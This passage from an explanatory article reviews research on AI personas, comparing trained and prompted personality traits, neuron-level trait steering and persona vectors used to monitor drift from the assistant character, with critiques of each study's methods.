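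The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, then measuring its accuracy on harder problems with 16 different personas. Stability is the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, so 1 means the persona makes no difference. Consistency measures how well the model stays in character in a separate role-playing test.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy with worst persona | Stability | Consistency |
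|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.6% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with personas in the training prompts | 41.0% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR made accuracy depend less on the persona, but the model stayed in character slightly less well. When two other models solved maths problems as a kindergartener, a judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's imitation in 50% of cases and that of Qwen3-32B, which has had RLVR, in 33%. This also suggests that RLVR makes models stay in character less well, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the two models also differ in size and family.

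Adding varied personas to the training prompts improved stability and consistency, even though the reward depended only on correct answers. A model can therefore learn to stay in character without the persona making its maths less accurate. Many current reasoning models have had training of this kind, which may help explain why o3-mini scored far above the average fourth-grader even when Srivatsa and colleagues told it to answer like one.

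### The same trait by training and by prompt

*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SPACE, a benchmark that compares prompted traits with trained ones. The paper uses the Thinking and Feeling preferences from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test. Thinking is a preference for logic and consistency, and Feeling is a preference for personal values and concern for others.

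They fine-tuned two versions of each of four small models on 12,159 pairs of answers, one to prefer the Thinking answer in each pair and the other to prefer the Feeling answer. They also prompted the original models either to "make decisions using objective logic and consistency" or to use empathy and personal values. Finally, they gave each trained version the prompt for the opposite preference.

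On a questionnaire, prompts had much more effect than training. The table shows the percentage of Feeling answers. Liu and colleagues did not run the questionnaire on a prompted Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Original | Feeling, trained | Feeling, prompted | Thinking, trained | Thinking, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 58.7 | | 39.1 | |
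| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 54.3 | 87.0 | 30.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 56.5 | 95.7 | 41.3 | 2.2 |

An opposing prompt also removed most of training's effect on the questionnaire answers. With a Thinking prompt, the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B gave 10.9% Feeling answers, almost as few as the original model gave with the same prompt.

Behaviour followed a different pattern. In one task, the model sees one past result from machine A and three from machine B, then chooses which to play. The next table shows how often it chose the machine with fewer results.

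| Model | Original | Feeling, trained | Feeling, prompted | Thinking, trained | Thinking, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3 | 31.3 | 63.3 | 84.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.0 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 37.5 | 47.6 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, the two prompts produced questionnaire results 85 points apart but machine choices only 15 points apart. The two kinds of training produced differences of 44 and 53 points. The questionnaire alone would have made the prompts look like the stronger method. The prompts still changed the choices of all four models, and on Qwen2.5 7B they changed them more than training did.

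The opposing prompt also left part of the trained behaviour in place. With a Thinking prompt, the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 66.3% of the time, up from 31.3%. The original model reached 78.6% with the same prompt. The prompt therefore shrank the difference between the two models from 43 points to 12, removing nearly three-quarters of the effect of training.

It is less clear what the training taught the models, and it is not obvious why concern for others should favour the better-tested machine. In a lottery task, all four Feeling-trained models chose option B more often than their originals did. The trained Llama 3.2 3B chose it in 91% of cases, compared with 58% for the original. The better-tested machine is also labelled B, so some of the apparent personality effect could be a preference for the letter. An experimenter could check this by swapping the labels.

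### Prompts that work against their own trait

On other tasks, a Feeling prompt had the opposite effect to Feeling training. One task asks whether an indirect reply, such as "I'd rather just go to bed", means yes, no or something else. Llama 3.2 3B called 24% of the replies unclear, compared with 72% after Feeling training, 6% with a Feeling prompt and 3% with a Thinking prompt. Both prompts reduced "unclear" answers in all four models, possibly because both begin by telling the model to make decisions.

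The lottery task shows the same problem. Llama 3.2 3B originally chose the riskier lottery in 54% of cases, but in 23% with either prompt. A developer who tried only the Thinking prompt might conclude that logical agents avoid risk, although the Feeling prompt had the same effect. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo prompt, so any added instruction might have had this effect.

This also affects their main conclusion, that the trained tendency persisted under an opposing prompt in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. They count the tendency as persistent unless the trained model differs from the original in one direction without the opposing prompt and in the other direction with it. If the prompt alone moves the original model the same way as training, the result counts as persistent even if training no longer has any effect. Cases with no change also count, including four from the two Llama models,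 which always chose the earlier of two payments whatever their training or prompt. Comparing the trained and original models under the same prompt, as in the machine example, is a better test.

The training effects were large enough to matter on at least some tasks. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on indirect replies rose from 59% to 71% after Thinking training and fell to 24% after Feeling training. But in 22 of 24 comparisons on standard tests of maths, science and reading, training changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points, so anyone relying on those tests would have seen almost no sign of the larger effects.

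Training can also conflict with task instructions. On a task that called for a single label, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave only the label in 580 of 1,009 cases. The Thinking-trained version did so in 819 cases and the Feeling-trained version in 77. The Feeling-trained version's other answers usually included an explanation, so software that expects only a label would fail on most of its output.

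### Steering personality neurons

Activation steering changes the model's internal activity directly, so there is no trait description for the model to misread or stop following. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues used it to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. For each trait, they looked for one group of neurons (small units inside the model) that were active much more often in text showing a high level of the trait than in text showing a low level, and another group with the reverse pattern. They then strengthened one group and suppressed the other while the model ran.

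The study tested ten conditions, high and low for each of five traits, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All ten raised the average score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. They also all lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points.

If extraversion itself improved instruction-following, introversion should have reduced it or at least helped much less. Let H be the change in score with the trait raised and L the change with it lowered. These can be split into a part that both directions share and a part that depends on the direction:

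shared part = (H + L) / 2

trait part = (H − L) / 2

On IFEval, both H and L are between 10.9 and 15.1 points for every trait, so the shared part is at least 10.9 points and the trait part is at most 2.1 in either direction. Most of the improvement must come from something all ten interventions share, such as shorter or plainer answers, rather than from any particular personality.

Direction mattered more across the tests as a whole. High openness beat low openness by an average of 11.2 points, and high extraversion beat low extraversion by 10.4. Chen and colleagues also report that 14 of 19 comparisons between high and low settings matched predictions from research on people. This is some evidence that the traits themselves matter, but one direction may simply disrupt the model more than the other. The experimenters compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, not with a placebo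 that changed the same number of unrelated neurons by the same amount.

The effects on reasoning may also depend on model size. Among five Qwen2.5 models, the changes in reasoning and maths were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion. Results from small models could therefore overstate how much steering would damage a larger one.

### Persona vectors

Other steering methods use a direction across many internal values rather than a set of neurons. Runjin Chen and colleagues call such directions persona vectors and use them to monitor and control character traits. A simple way to find one is to average the model's activations (its internal values) over answers that show the trait, and subtract the average over answers that do not. If v is the resulting vector and h the activations at some point in an answer, then

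steering: h′ = h + αv

monitoring: p = (h · v) / |v|

The number α sets the strength and direction of the change, like a trait setting. The projection p measures how far the activations already point towards the trait. With a vector for scepticism, a developer could plot p at every turn to see whether it falls as the conversation gets longer, without asking the model to describe itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this kind of monitoring to a model's default character. It projects the model's activations onto the main direction along which they differ between roles. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. An agent with a high empathy setting is likely to have many therapy-like conversations, so tests of that setting should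 include long ones.

The stability in coding seems to contradict the drift that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions. But they used mostly newer models and real sessions with tools, and measured answers to personal questions instead of activations. They also could not restore the behaviour by steering along one internal direction. A change in p is therefore a reason to inspect the agent's actions, but it does not prove that the agent's behaviour has changed.

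Fine-tuning does not depend on text from the start of the conversation. Leins and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training on whole conversations reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55%. But the default assistant character also comes from training, and it drifted in most of the models Ding and colleagues tested. So trained traits, like prompted ones, need testing late in realistic conversations.
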